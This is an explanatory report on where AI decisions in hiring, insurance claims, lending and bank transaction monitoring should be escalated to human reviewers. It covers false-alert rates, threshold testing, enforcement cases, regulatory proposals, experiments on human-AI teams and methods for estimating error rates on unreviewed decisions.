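Reviewing every rejection properly takes many hours for one post and is rarely practical across a large firm. Suppose an employer receives 100,000 applications a year and rejects 95% of them on the CV. At ten minutes each, reviewing those rejections would take about 15,800 hours, or the working year of nearly nine recruiters. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on a CV. At that speed, the review would take only about 820 hours, which many large employers could manage. But in Li and colleagues' own data, the recruiters' choices had almost no relationship to whom the firm later hired, so a second review at that speed would be mostly a formality.

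Reading only the applications just below the cut-off takes much less time and helps with close calls, where a small error in the score changes the outcome. It won't help an engineer ranked 350th because the software misread the layout of her CV.

An employer can find some of the good applicants it rejects by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants, say 200 a year. If 20 of them are good enough for an offer, then roughly one in ten of the people it rejects meets its standard, and it can check what those 20 have in common. At $100 an interview, this costs $20,000 a year. The exploring model does something similar but concentrates on the applicants whose quality is most uncertain.

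For most employers, the best place to start is probably the design of the filter. Suppose a rule against six-month career gaps rejects 5,000 people a year. Reading all their applications would take more than 800 hours, but a senior recruiter could read 100 of them in about 17 hours. If she finds parents, carers and people who have recovered from an illness, many of whom could do the job, she can remove the rule and change the outcome for everyone it would have excluded.

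## What do missed and false alerts cost in transaction monitoring?

A bank can test its monitoring rules by examining some of the transactions that raised no alert, just as an employer can test a career-gap filter by reading some of the applications it removed. The bank has to do this separately for payment fraud, where it must decide within seconds, and for money laundering, where a review can take weeks.

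Customers also usually phone a bank within days if it misses a fraud against them or wrongly blocks a payment such as rent, but nobody phones to report that it missed their money laundering.

### From alert to report

Suppose a student's account receives $38,000 in a month from 14 people, and she sends nearly all of it abroad. The alert typically goes through four steps:

1. A rule, which banks call a scenario, compares the account with a limit, such as $20,000 a month in incoming transfers. Some banks use a model that scores how unusual the activity is. Anything above the line becomes an alert.
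2. A first reviewer compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer. If the file shows that relatives are paying her tuition fees at a foreign university, the reviewer may close the alert.
3. Otherwise an investigator opens a case, examines linked accounts and the people who sent the money, and may ask the student about the payments.
4. The investigator or a compliance officer files a confidential suspicious activity report with the authorities or closes the case.

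American banks have 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after detecting facts that justify one, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. If the activity continues, the bank can file again. America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements* gives a timetable in which the second report covers the next 90 days and is due 150 days after detection.

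By then the student's $38,000 is long gone. A money-laundering alert seldom stops the payment that triggered it, so its value lies mostly in what the police learn and what the bank does about the account. AI can set the alert threshold in the first step, close alerts in the second or draft the report in the fourth, and a mistake at any of these steps can end the inquiry.

### Are 90–95% of alerts false?

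Software companies and trade articles often repeat this claim. Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, attributes the range to a report by the consultancy PwC. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* attributes "more than 90%" to McKinsey and 85–90% to Everest Group, both also consultancies. The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* gives 95% and cites a legal journal. The figures trace back to consultancies and a trade publication, not to a published count of alerts, and several of those who repeat the claim sell a remedy.

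The figures also change as people repeat them. Sanction Scanner estimates that a bank with 1,000 alerts a day can spend 450 to 712.5 hours on activity that is mostly legitimate, at 30 to 45 minutes per alert. Those hours assume false-alert rates of 90% and 95%, but the company had just quoted 85–90%, which would give 425 to 675 hours. SAS's *What is Transaction Monitoring in AML?* puts the share of cases worth investigating between 0.5% and 7%, so firms could be examining anything from 8.8 million to 124 million false cases, a range too wide to be much use for planning staffing.

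A survey published in 2018 by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, found that 19 institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is one report for every 25 alerts, so 96% of alerts led to no report if each report came from a single alert. If the average report combined two alerts, the share falls to 92%. Some reports start with a tip from branch staff rather than an alert, which raises the share. The institute lobbies for lighter requirements, and the data are nearly a decade old. Still, about 90–95% of alerts at large American banks seem to have led to no report at that time.

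That differs from the share that were false. US banks must report on suspicion and don't have to prove a crime. Under the test quoted in Davis Polk (2025), a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the transaction is designed to evade reporting rules. The student may be passing on stolen money, or she may be collecting rent for a shared house owned by a landlord overseas. A report about her would show only that the bank found the payments suspicious. If a reviewer instead closes the alert because of a letter about tuition fees, the student could still be passing on stolen money, because the letter may be forged.

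Police follow-up is also an inconclusive measure. In the 2018 survey, banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement said a median of 4% of their reports led to one, but investigators can search the reports without telling the bank. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that 72% of the staff it surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank secrecy reports, which include reports of large cash transactions, in their investigations.

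The false-alert rate also depends on how cautious the bank is. Suppose a bank files 40 reports from 1,000 alerts, so 96% of its alerts count as false. After a competitor is fined, the bank's lawyers urge investigators to report doubtful cases, and they file 100 reports from the same number of alerts. The rate drops to 90%, although the monitoring system is unchanged and has found no additional crime. A model trained on those reports would learn to flag the kinds of doubtful cases the lawyers wanted reported, along with any signs of money laundering.

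### What false alerts cost customers

The banks in the 2018 survey spent about $2.4 billion on compliance in a year, or $150 per alert. The $150 figure overstates the cost of a review, because the money also paid for identity checks, cash reports and sanctions work. A first review costs the bank $30 to $45 if it takes 30 to 45 minutes and an analyst costs $60 an hour.

A false alert does the customer no harm if the first reviewer closes it. Serious harm begins when the bank freezes or closes her account. In Britain, a bank that suspects it is holding criminal money normally asks the National Crime Agency for consent before moving it. The agency has seven working days to reply. If it refuses, the freeze can last another 31 days, and a court can extend it. The bank may be unable to explain the delay, because telling a customer that it has reported her can be a crime. If her salary goes into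 that account, she could miss a month's rent because of an unfounded suspicion.

In February 2024 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that eight banks had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, about 2.7% of the total. The closed accounts include those of dormant companies and firms that ignored requests for information, so the figures don't show how many closures were mistaken or followed an alert.

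The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the US Treasury bureau that administers the anti-money-laundering rules. In its proposed programme rule, FinCEN (2026) wants banks to base account closures on legitimate risks and relevant facts, and encourages them to judge each customer relationship individually. It warns that dropping whole categories of customers can push them outside the regulated system, where crime is harder to detect. Closing the accounts of all money-transfer businesses, the authority table's level 5 example, could therefore make monitoring worse as well as harm honest firms.

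British customers whose contracts date from 28 April 2026 or later generally get 90 days' notice and an explanation before their account is closed, but there are exceptions for suspected serious crime. A customer who is wrongly suspected may therefore get neither. Banks can reduce this harm by deciding separately whether to report a customer and whether to close the account, since suspicion may be enough for a report but is weak grounds for a closure.

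### Who pays for a missed fraud?

A bank can't have an analyst review every doubtful payment within seconds, but it can delay some of them. Since October 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days while they contact the customer or the police.

In 2024, criminals tricked people and businesses in Britain into sending them £450.7 million in about 186,000 cases, according to the trade body UK Finance. The average loss was roughly £2,400. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most individual victims for such payments made within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. They can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud, and can usually deduct up to £100.

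This duty changes the threshold that makes financial sense for the bank. Suppose holding and checking a payment costs £12 and always reveals a fraud. On a £2,400 payment:

| Loss that the sending bank counts | Amount | Check the payment above this chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the customer bears it all | £0 | Never |
| Its half of the reimbursement | £1,200 | 1% |
| The whole loss | £2,400 | 0.5% |

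The duty moves the bank much of the way towards the threshold based on everyone's losses, but moves it less far for large payments. If a buyer sends a £200,000 house deposit to a criminal, the two banks together owe at most £85,000, and she may lose the other £115,000.

Making the receiving bank pay half gives it a reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money. The 14 senders who paid the student may be fraud victims, in which case her bank's money-laundering alert and their fraud complaints concern the same crime. A bank that has separate teams for money laundering and fraud can miss the connection.

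EU negotiators agreed on a narrower duty in November 2025, aimed mainly at frauds in which criminals pose as the customer's bank. US law generally protects customers against payments they didn't authorise, so it leaves out many people who were tricked into sending money themselves. A bank that counted only its own losses would therefore set different thresholds for the same fraud in London and New York.

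### The TD Bank case

In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit money laundering and to related failures, and agreed to pay US authorities about $3.1 billion. The Department of Justice said the bank had not monitored 92% of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. A regulator also capped the assets of its American retail banks, which limits their growth.

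Most of these transactions were missed because no analyst or model ever assessed them. The bank had excluded domestic electronic transfers and most cheques from automatic monitoring, and it kept its compliance budget flat while its business grew. The penalty would have paid for about 20 million alert reviews at $150 each.

The penalty can't be converted into a useful cost per missed alert, because nobody knows how many alerts proper monitoring would have raised. Penalties also don't rise steadily with each miss. A bank usually pays nothing for overlooking one launderer but may pay billions for overlooking a whole class of transactions. FinCEN's proposal would make this distinction explicit. FinCEN acknowledges that banks cannot detect every illicit transaction, and it would take major action against a bank with a properly designed programme only for "significant or systemic" failures to carry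 it out, such as using systems that don't capture material volumes or types of transactions.

If a bank puts only its expected fines into the threshold formula, the cost of one missed alert will be close to zero, however much the victims of the crime lost.

### Testing above and below the line

Banks commonly adjust a scenario by sampling activity on both sides of its limit. Analysts review the samples as if they were all ordinary alerts, preferably without knowing which side each one came from. Suppose the scenario for student accounts raises an alert above $20,000 a month, and the bank samples 300 accounts from each of three bands:

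| Incoming transfers in a month | Accounts in the band | Worth reporting, out of 300 sampled | Estimated reports a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000–$15,000 (no alert now) | 2,400 | 1 | 8 |
| $15,000–$20,000 (no alert now) | 900 | 15 | 45 |
| $20,000–$25,000 (alert now) | 500 | 18 | 30 |

Alerts just below $20,000 lead to reports nearly as often as those just above it, at 5% against 6%, so $20,000 is a poor limit. Lowering it to $15,000 adds 900 alerts and about 45 reports. At 45 minutes per alert, each extra report takes 15 hours of review. Lowering it further to $10,000 would add another 2,400 alerts but only about eight reports, at 225 hours each. The bank would probably stop at $15,000. At $60 an hour, it would then be valuing a report at between $900 and $13,500, though nobody has measured what a report is worth.

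With only one find in a sample of 300, the true rate in the lowest band could be as high as 1.6% (with 95% confidence). That would mean about 38 reports a month, at 47 hours each. The bank might want a larger sample before settling on $15,000.

The samples can also justify raising the limit. If none of the 300 accounts sampled in the top band had been worth reporting, moving the limit to $25,000 would save 375 hours a month. But that result would only rule out a rate of reportable accounts above about 1%, so the bank could still miss as many as five reports a month.

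This test is useful only if the bank acts on the results. In 2018, US Bank agreed to pay $613 million in penalties after authorities found that it had capped its alerts to suit its staffing. Its below-the-line tests had found that between 30% and 80% of the sampled transactions warranted a report, but the bank stopped the tests and kept the caps. In Britain, the FCA fined HSBC £63.9 million in 2021, partly because some of its thresholds made it almost impossible for the scenarios to detect anything suspicious.

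Below-the-line sampling would not have exposed the main fault at TD Bank, because it draws only on transactions the scenario covers. Finding that kind of gap requires comparing the total value in the monitoring system with the total in the bank's accounts.

### What AI triage has achieved

In triage, a model scores the alerts that the scenarios raise, and the bank reviews the riskiest first or automatically closes the least risky. Eddin and colleagues at Feedzai, a fraud-software company, tested this in 2021 on a real bank's data. Their model removed 80% of the false alerts and kept more than 90% of the true ones. Whether an alert counted as true or false depended largely on the bank's own past decisions.

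Suppose a bank with 10,000 alerts, 400 of them worth reporting, gets the same result. The model closes 7,680 alerts correctly and as many as 40 wrongly. At 45 minutes per alert, this saves about 5,800 hours, or roughly 145 hours for each lost report. The bank in the student example was willing to spend 15 hours to find one report but not 225, so by that standard the trade is debatable.

Only about one in 190 closed alerts would have been worth reporting, so a random sample of 300 has a 21% chance of containing none. A bank that checks such a sample could easily conclude that its model makes no mistakes.

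*Project Aurora*, a 2023 study by the Bank for International Settlements, found that network analysis of pooled data could detect up to three times as many laundering networks with up to 80% fewer false alerts. The data were synthetic, and much of the gain depended on combining payment data across banks or countries, which a single bank usually can't do. By their own account, HSBC and its supplier Google found two to four times as much suspicious activity with 60% fewer alerts.

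In a 2020 study of data from the Norwegian bank DNB, Jullum and colleagues found that leaving closed alerts or ordinary transactions out of the training data can weaken a model. In payment fraud, Wedge and colleagues cut false alarms by 54% in a 2018 study of about 1.9 million card transactions from a large bank. Payment fraud is easier to model because cardholders eventually report most of the fraud the bank missed.

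A promise of 70–80% fewer false alerts, such as Sanction Scanner's, means little without the number of true alerts lost, because any bank can cut its false alerts by 80% if it raises its alert thresholds far enough.

### May software close an alert?

FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed changes to the US anti-money-laundering programme rules in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the agencies' rules as proposals in late October. FinCEN's version would take effect 12 months after it issues a final rule, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). Until then, banks don't have to build the government's list of priority threats into their programmes, according to FinCEN's *Program NPRM FactSheet* (2026).

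The proposal encourages banks to use AI but requires no particular technology. Under it, responsible experiments wouldn't by themselves add to a bank's risk of enforcement, and effective use of AI would count in the bank's favour. It does not approve any particular rule for closing alerts. *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026), published on Mondaq by the consultancy K2 Integrity, lists the effective deployment of AI among the reforms that the proposal leaves for later. FinCEN also cautions banks against automatically dismissing signs that customers are splitting payments to stay under a limit. The caution concerns how banks assess their risks, but software that closed every such alert unread would be hard to reconcile with it.

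Guidance from October 2025 already allows some automation. After filing a report, banks don't need a separate manual review to see whether the activity has continued, and can rely on reasonably designed controls, "automated or otherwise", according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity*. They also don't have to document a decision not to file. The industry had complained about the paperwork, and FinCEN (2025) said the guidance would help direct resources to the most serious threats. But a bank that closes alerts automatically still needs to record the score, the data and the reason for each closure. Otherwise it can't check a sample of closures for mistakes or show an examiner that its controls are reasonably designed.

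The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets firms make decisions with AI but requires meaningful human intervention in some of them, including decisions to refuse or end a customer relationship or to change how closely the firm checks a customer. The regulation doesn't list closing an alert, though it might cover a closure that also lowered the customer's risk rating.

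Britain's regulations require firms to scrutinise transactions throughout the customer relationship, but don't expressly require a person to close each alert. However, staff who have reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering commit a crime if they fail to report it. Parliament wrote that offence in 2002 with people in mind, and the law doesn't specify what happens when only software has detected the grounds for suspicion.

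The authority table puts closing an alert at level 3, where an analyst approves it first. A bank could reasonably move its lowest-scoring alerts to level 2 and let software close them, if people check a large enough sample and can reopen any closed alert. Rabobank's American subsidiary shows what can go wrong if nobody reopens them. It kept a list of "verified" customers whose alerts staff didn't investigate, even when those customers' activity changed dramatically. In 2018 it pleaded guilty to obstructing its regulator and forfeited more than $360 million.

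## Do human reviewers catch the errors sent to them?

Sending an alert to an analyst helps only if she is likely to notice something the software missed. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an algorithm, so it applies to AI more directly than much of the evidence on error costs. But few of the experiments took place in a working claims department or bank.

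### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer helps most when she has information the AI lacks. Suppose a system proposes to refuse a storm claim because the photographs seem to show old damage. A claims handler who looks at the same photographs can only give a second opinion on them. But if she phones the roofer who repaired the house last spring, she may learn that the damage is new.

A reviewer needs time to judge a case and authority to act on that judgment. Managers at naviHealth reportedly required staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of an algorithm's projection. Staff under such a rule have little authority, even if they sign every decision.

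Penalties for disagreeing with the system can be hard to see from outside. Suppose approving a proposal takes a reviewer 5 minutes, but rejecting it takes 25 because she has to write a justification and get a supervisor's signature. If she wrongly overrides the system, people will also blame her, whereas if she wrongly agrees with it, she can blame the system. A firm can reduce this imbalance by asking for the same short written reason for approvals and rejections.

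### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small.

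Results differ greatly between tasks, which the average doesn't show. In one set of experiments, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying bird photographs, people were 81% accurate and the AI was again 73% accurate, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

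The comparison with the AI alone matters most for setting an escalation threshold, because the firm would use the AI's answer if it didn't escalate the case. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was the better of the two, but when the person was better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, suggest that people working with generative AI still do worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall gain or loss when it was limited to studies from 2022–23, which might have meant that the problem was going away. The 2026 update covers 420 papers on generative AI. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of the two. People with AI did beat people alone, by 0.53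 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. AI agents found and coded the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction.

These averages may understate what escalation can achieve. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, usually on every case. A threshold sends people only the cases where the AI is least reliable. Reviewers may do better than the AI on those cases, but they may also do worse, as the car lender's underwriters did on complex loans.

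The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the storm claim, where the system could compare the estimate with the policy and the handler could find out when the damage happened.

Feedback may matter too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 review and found that only ten told participants whether their answers had been right. When the AI explained its advice and people got this feedback, the two together tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. The 0.30 estimate comes from 24 results and could be due to chance, and no study varied the feedback experimentally. If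 the finding holds, payment-fraud analysts are well placed to improve because customers soon report many of their mistakes, whereas recruiters and money-laundering analysts rarely find out about theirs.

### Biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to a biased hiring tool. Their 528 participants were online workers, not professional recruiters. In each of four scenarios, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Four candidates, two White and two from one other racial group, were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified.

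Without AI advice, participants favoured White and non-White candidates about equally. When a simulated AI gave recommendations for a high-status job, participants chose a White majority 90% of the time if it recommended only the White candidates and 9% of the time if it recommended only the non-White candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, their choices closely matched its recommendations. Even participants who thought the advice was poor moved towards it in some scenarios.

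The 90% figure means that participants usually chose both recommended candidates and one other, since three choices from the four qualified candidates always split two to one. No single choice was a mistake, because the candidates were equally good. The harm appears only across many vacancies, and each participant saw the extreme bias once. A recruiter who reads one shortlist at a time is in much the same position, so an employer has to look for this kind of bias in its overall selection rates.

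A larger experiment with professionals produced a different pattern. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task, such as adding numbers or repaying a loan.

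About a third of the participants had no AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and discriminatory models equally often. Even when a model clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's own account, says overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Yet the advice affected the outcome. Participants favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the discriminatory model. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

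Participants also earned no more with AI than without it, although most would have earned significantly more by always following either model. The models had learned from the same pool of applicants, which probably made their advice unusually good. Participants often overrode the AI but still picked up some of its bias.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. A firm that wants reviewers to protect customers therefore has to make that an explicit part of their job.

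### Do oversight rules protect people?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how officials should oversee algorithms. Green argues that most of them wrongly assume people can provide this oversight. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often departed from algorithms' recommendations, but typically to detain defendants whom the algorithm would have released.

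Green's more serious criticism is that oversight rules help flawed tools gain acceptance. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm's accuracy by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, even though managers chose the tool and designed the process. A private firm can do the same by giving a claims system a lower risk grade because a handler signs off on its refusals.

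Much of Green's evidence concerns courts, police and older algorithms, and he acknowledges a counterexample. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's errors. They had information from the person making the report as well as the score, which is the kind of advantage a reviewer needs.

Others think human involvement has value beyond catching errors. *Better together*, a legal article on the EU's AI Act, connects oversight with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. A patient may reasonably want a doctor to explain a refusal of care even if the doctor is no more accurate than the software. The German research institute HIIG argues that human judgement is indispensable in lending, especially in ambiguous cases. The car-loan experiment suggests lenders should test this claim before relying on it.

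Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. A firm could apply the same principle by testing the AI alone, staff alone and staff with the AI on cases with known answers. If staff don't improve on the AI's decisions, the firm should change the review or the system before launch.

### How many cases can people review?

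Suppose a firm makes 10,000 decisions a day and employs 25 reviewers. Each has six productive hours a day, and a proper review takes 12 minutes:

25 × 6 × 60 ÷ 12 = 750 reviews a day, or 7.5% of decisions

Suppose also that each check costs $12 and catches three-quarters of errors without introducing any, and that each error costs $800. By the cost formula, review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2%. If 2,000 of the day's decisions meet that condition but the firm can review only 750, it should review the 750 riskiest. If those are the cases with at least a 6% chance of error, the firm's actual threshold is 6%.

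Just below that threshold, a $12 check would save about $36. If the 1,250 unreviewed cases above 2% have an average error rate of 3.5%, reviewing them would cost $15,000 a day and save roughly $26,000. That gives managers a reason to hire the 42 additional reviewers the firm would need.

If the firm sets the threshold at 2% without hiring anyone, the backlog will grow by 1,250 cases a day. After five days, it will amount to more than eight days' work. But managers will more likely press staff to keep up, which would cut the time per case from 12 minutes to 4.5.

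If 10% of the riskiest 750 cases are wrong, they contain 75 errors, and 12-minute reviews catch about 56 of them. All 2,000 cases contain about 119 errors, so the faster reviews have to catch 47% of them to match that result. If they catch only 30%, the firm reviews nearly three times as many cases but catches 36 errors instead of 56. Its records will still show that a person reviewed every escalated case. How much accuracy reviewers lose when they hurry depends on the task, so the firm has to measure it.

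A firm can't base the threshold on how many cases its reviewers can handle where the law requires a review. An insurer with too few clinicians has to hire more or issue fewer refusals. A bank shouldn't hide a shortage of analysts by capping the number of alerts, as US Bank did. If a firm does base the threshold on reviewer capacity, someone senior should know what is being left unreviewed and accept the risk.

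A firm can also have more review capacity than it needs. If only 300 cases justify a review, filling the other 450 review slots with low-risk cases could do harm, because reviewers sometimes reverse correct decisions. Longer reviews of the 300, or checks on a random sample, would be a better use of the time.

### Which reviewer gets which case?

When reviewers have limited capacity, sending each case to the best available reviewer can be a mistake. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more case. Ana has a 95% chance of getting the first case right and Ben has a 90% chance. On the second, Ana has a 90% chance and Ben has a 60% chance. If Ana takes the first case because she is better at it, and Ben takes the second, the expected number of errors is 0.45. If they swap cases, it is 0.20.

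Alves and colleagues built their fraud-review system to solve this problem for a whole team. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. The second model learns from past cases that were each decided by one analyst, which is usually all the data a bank has. A solver then divides each batch of alerts between the analysts and the fraud model to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload. The bank can change the workloads each day without retraining the models, such as when someone is on holiday.

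In one of the six scenarios, the fraud model alone had an error score of 4.6 per 100 alerts, counting each accepted fraudster as 1. Assigning alerts at random to the model and nine simulated analysts cut this to 4.0, and the solver cut it to 3.4. In another, the method was not clearly better than random assignment, and its predictions of which analyst decisions would be right were worse than guessing. A firm should therefore test those predictions before using them to assign work, particularly since real analysts get tired and learn.

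Matching cases to skill also makes analysts harder to compare. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, her error rate may be higher than a weaker colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving every analyst randomly selected cases, which would also show whether someone's skills have changed.

### Designing a better review

A firm can hide the AI's proposal until the reviewer has recorded her own decision. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think before accepting it. One of these designs had them decide first. People liked these designs less, however. If the extra step adds three minutes to a 12-minute review, the 25 reviewers can handle 600 cases a day instead of 750.

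Hiding the AI's proposal from reviewers also fails if they can guess it. When an insurer sends them only the proposed refusals, they can infer that the AI proposed refusing every file in the queue. Mixing in some files that the AI would approve makes the proposal harder to guess, but those files also use up review capacity.

A firm can measure reviewers' accuracy directly by planting test cases to which it already knows the answer. The unqualified candidate in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues served this purpose. Participants chose that candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), although the AI never recommended that choice.

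Two planted errors per reviewer per day would take up 50 of the 750 places. After 20 working days, a reviewer who has caught 30 of 40 has a measured rate of 75%, but her true rate could be from about 60% to 86%. That range is too wide for ranking staff, but the team's 1,000 test cases give a figure accurate to about three percentage points. The firm also needs planted cases in which the AI is right, to see how often reviewers reverse correct decisions. The main weakness is that people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases.

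Second reviewers can catch errors nobody thought to plant, but using them halves the number of cases a team can review. Suppose each reviewer misses 25% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Two reviewers together catch about 84% of the errors in the cases they see, compared with 75% for one, but the team can cover only 375 cases a day instead of 750. If those 375 cases contain 50 of the 75 errors in the full queue, double review catches 42 errors, while single review of all 750 cases catches 56. Second review therefore makes most sense for the most serious decisions or a random sample. The second reviewer should not see the first one's answer, because it could influence her just as the AI's advice would.

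### What override rates can show

The override rate, the share of AI proposals that reviewers change, is easy to collect and easy to misinterpret. Using the earlier symbols, it equals:

override rate = r × q + (1 − r) × w

Here r is the share of proposals that are wrong, q the share of errors that reviewers catch, and w the share of correct proposals they wrongly reverse. One number can't identify all three. Suppose four reviewers each receive 1,000 cases, 100 of them wrong:

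| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct proposals reversed | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| Checks carefully | 90 | 10 | 10% | 20 |
| Overrides one case in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 10% | 180 |
| Overrides freely, with little skill | 60 | 240 | 30% | 280 |

The second and third reviewers have the same override rate, but one leaves nine times as many wrong decisions as the other. The reviewer who approves everything does better than both reviewers who override without skill. An override rate can also be low because the AI is nearly always right, or high because it is often wrong.

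Green criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign of inadequate oversight, because the guidance encourages overrides without showing that they improve decisions. He argues that if an algorithm needs many overrides to be trustworthy, the agency should improve it or stop using it. An override quota in a firm would have a similar effect, because reviewers who have to change 5% of proposals will find that many to change.

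Changes in the override rate are more useful than its level, provided the firm knows what else has changed. When the queue in the capacity example grows from the riskiest 750 cases to 2,000, the rate should fall from 7.5% to about 4.5% even if reviewers are just as careful, because errors are less common in the added cases. If it falls to 2%, reviewers are probably rushing, and their results on the planted cases should confirm it.

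## How can error rates be estimated when most outcomes are never seen?

Planted cases and second reviews measure how well people handle the decisions sent to them. The threshold formula also needs the error rate among decisions that no person reviews, and the firm never learns the right answer for many of those. Most research on this problem concerns bail, lending and medicine. Newer methods for choosing thresholds come from tests of AI systems, but those tests rarely involve claims or job applications.

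### The selective-labels problem

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The decision determines which outcomes, or "labels", anyone sees. A judge who releases a defendant on bail soon learns whether he returns to court, but if she keeps him in jail, nobody can learn whether he would have returned. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medicine has an older version of the problem, called verification bias. A diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if only some patients go on to the definitive examination.

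For any outcome, such as default on a loan:

overall rate = share seen × rate among the seen + share hidden × rate among the hidden

The firm knows everything on the right-hand side except the last rate. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The default rate across all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7%, if every declined applicant would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have. Ten times as many applications would not narrow this range if the bank accepted the same share.

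The problem takes a different form in each workflow:

- Claims: an insurer seldom learns that a refusal was wrong unless someone contests it, which is why the share of wrong Medicare Advantage denials could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.
- Underwriting: a lender sees repayments only from applicants it approved.
- Hiring: an employer sees job performance only from people it hired.
- Transaction monitoring: a bank investigates mostly the activity that raised an alert.

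D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a microlending company. When a model and a loan officer disagreed, repayment records could show which was right only if the officer had approved the loan. The uncertainty is therefore limited to cases where the model would be more lenient than current practice. Suppose loan officers refuse 4,000 of 10,000 mortgage applicants, and a model would have approved 700 of those refused. If a repaid mortgage earns $6,000 and a default costs $80,000, approving the 700 could bring anything from a $4.2 million gain to a $56 million loss. With 70 such applicants, the range would be a tenth as wide, so a lender risks less by moving its threshold in small steps.

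### Auditing files at random

The simplest remedy is to randomly sample files the system completed and have a person decide each one again. This assumes that a careful reviewer can find the right answer. A reviewer can check a windscreen payment by reading the policy and phoning the repairer, but has little more information about a declined loan than the model had.

The cases chosen at random for review have to come from the decisions whose error rate is being estimated. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes this point about AI-written answers, where judging a release rule requires expert evaluations of the answers it would release. An insurer therefore can't use the error rate among appeals or escalated cases to estimate the error rate among claims its system pays without human review.

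An AI judge can reduce the cost of an audit. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the judge scores some of the items and a person receives only those where a human answer would add enough evidence. In numerical experiments, this cost up to 39% less than using only people or only the AI judge, whichever was cheaper. If the judge's error rate is unknown, the firm first needs a pilot sample that both the judge and a person have assessed.

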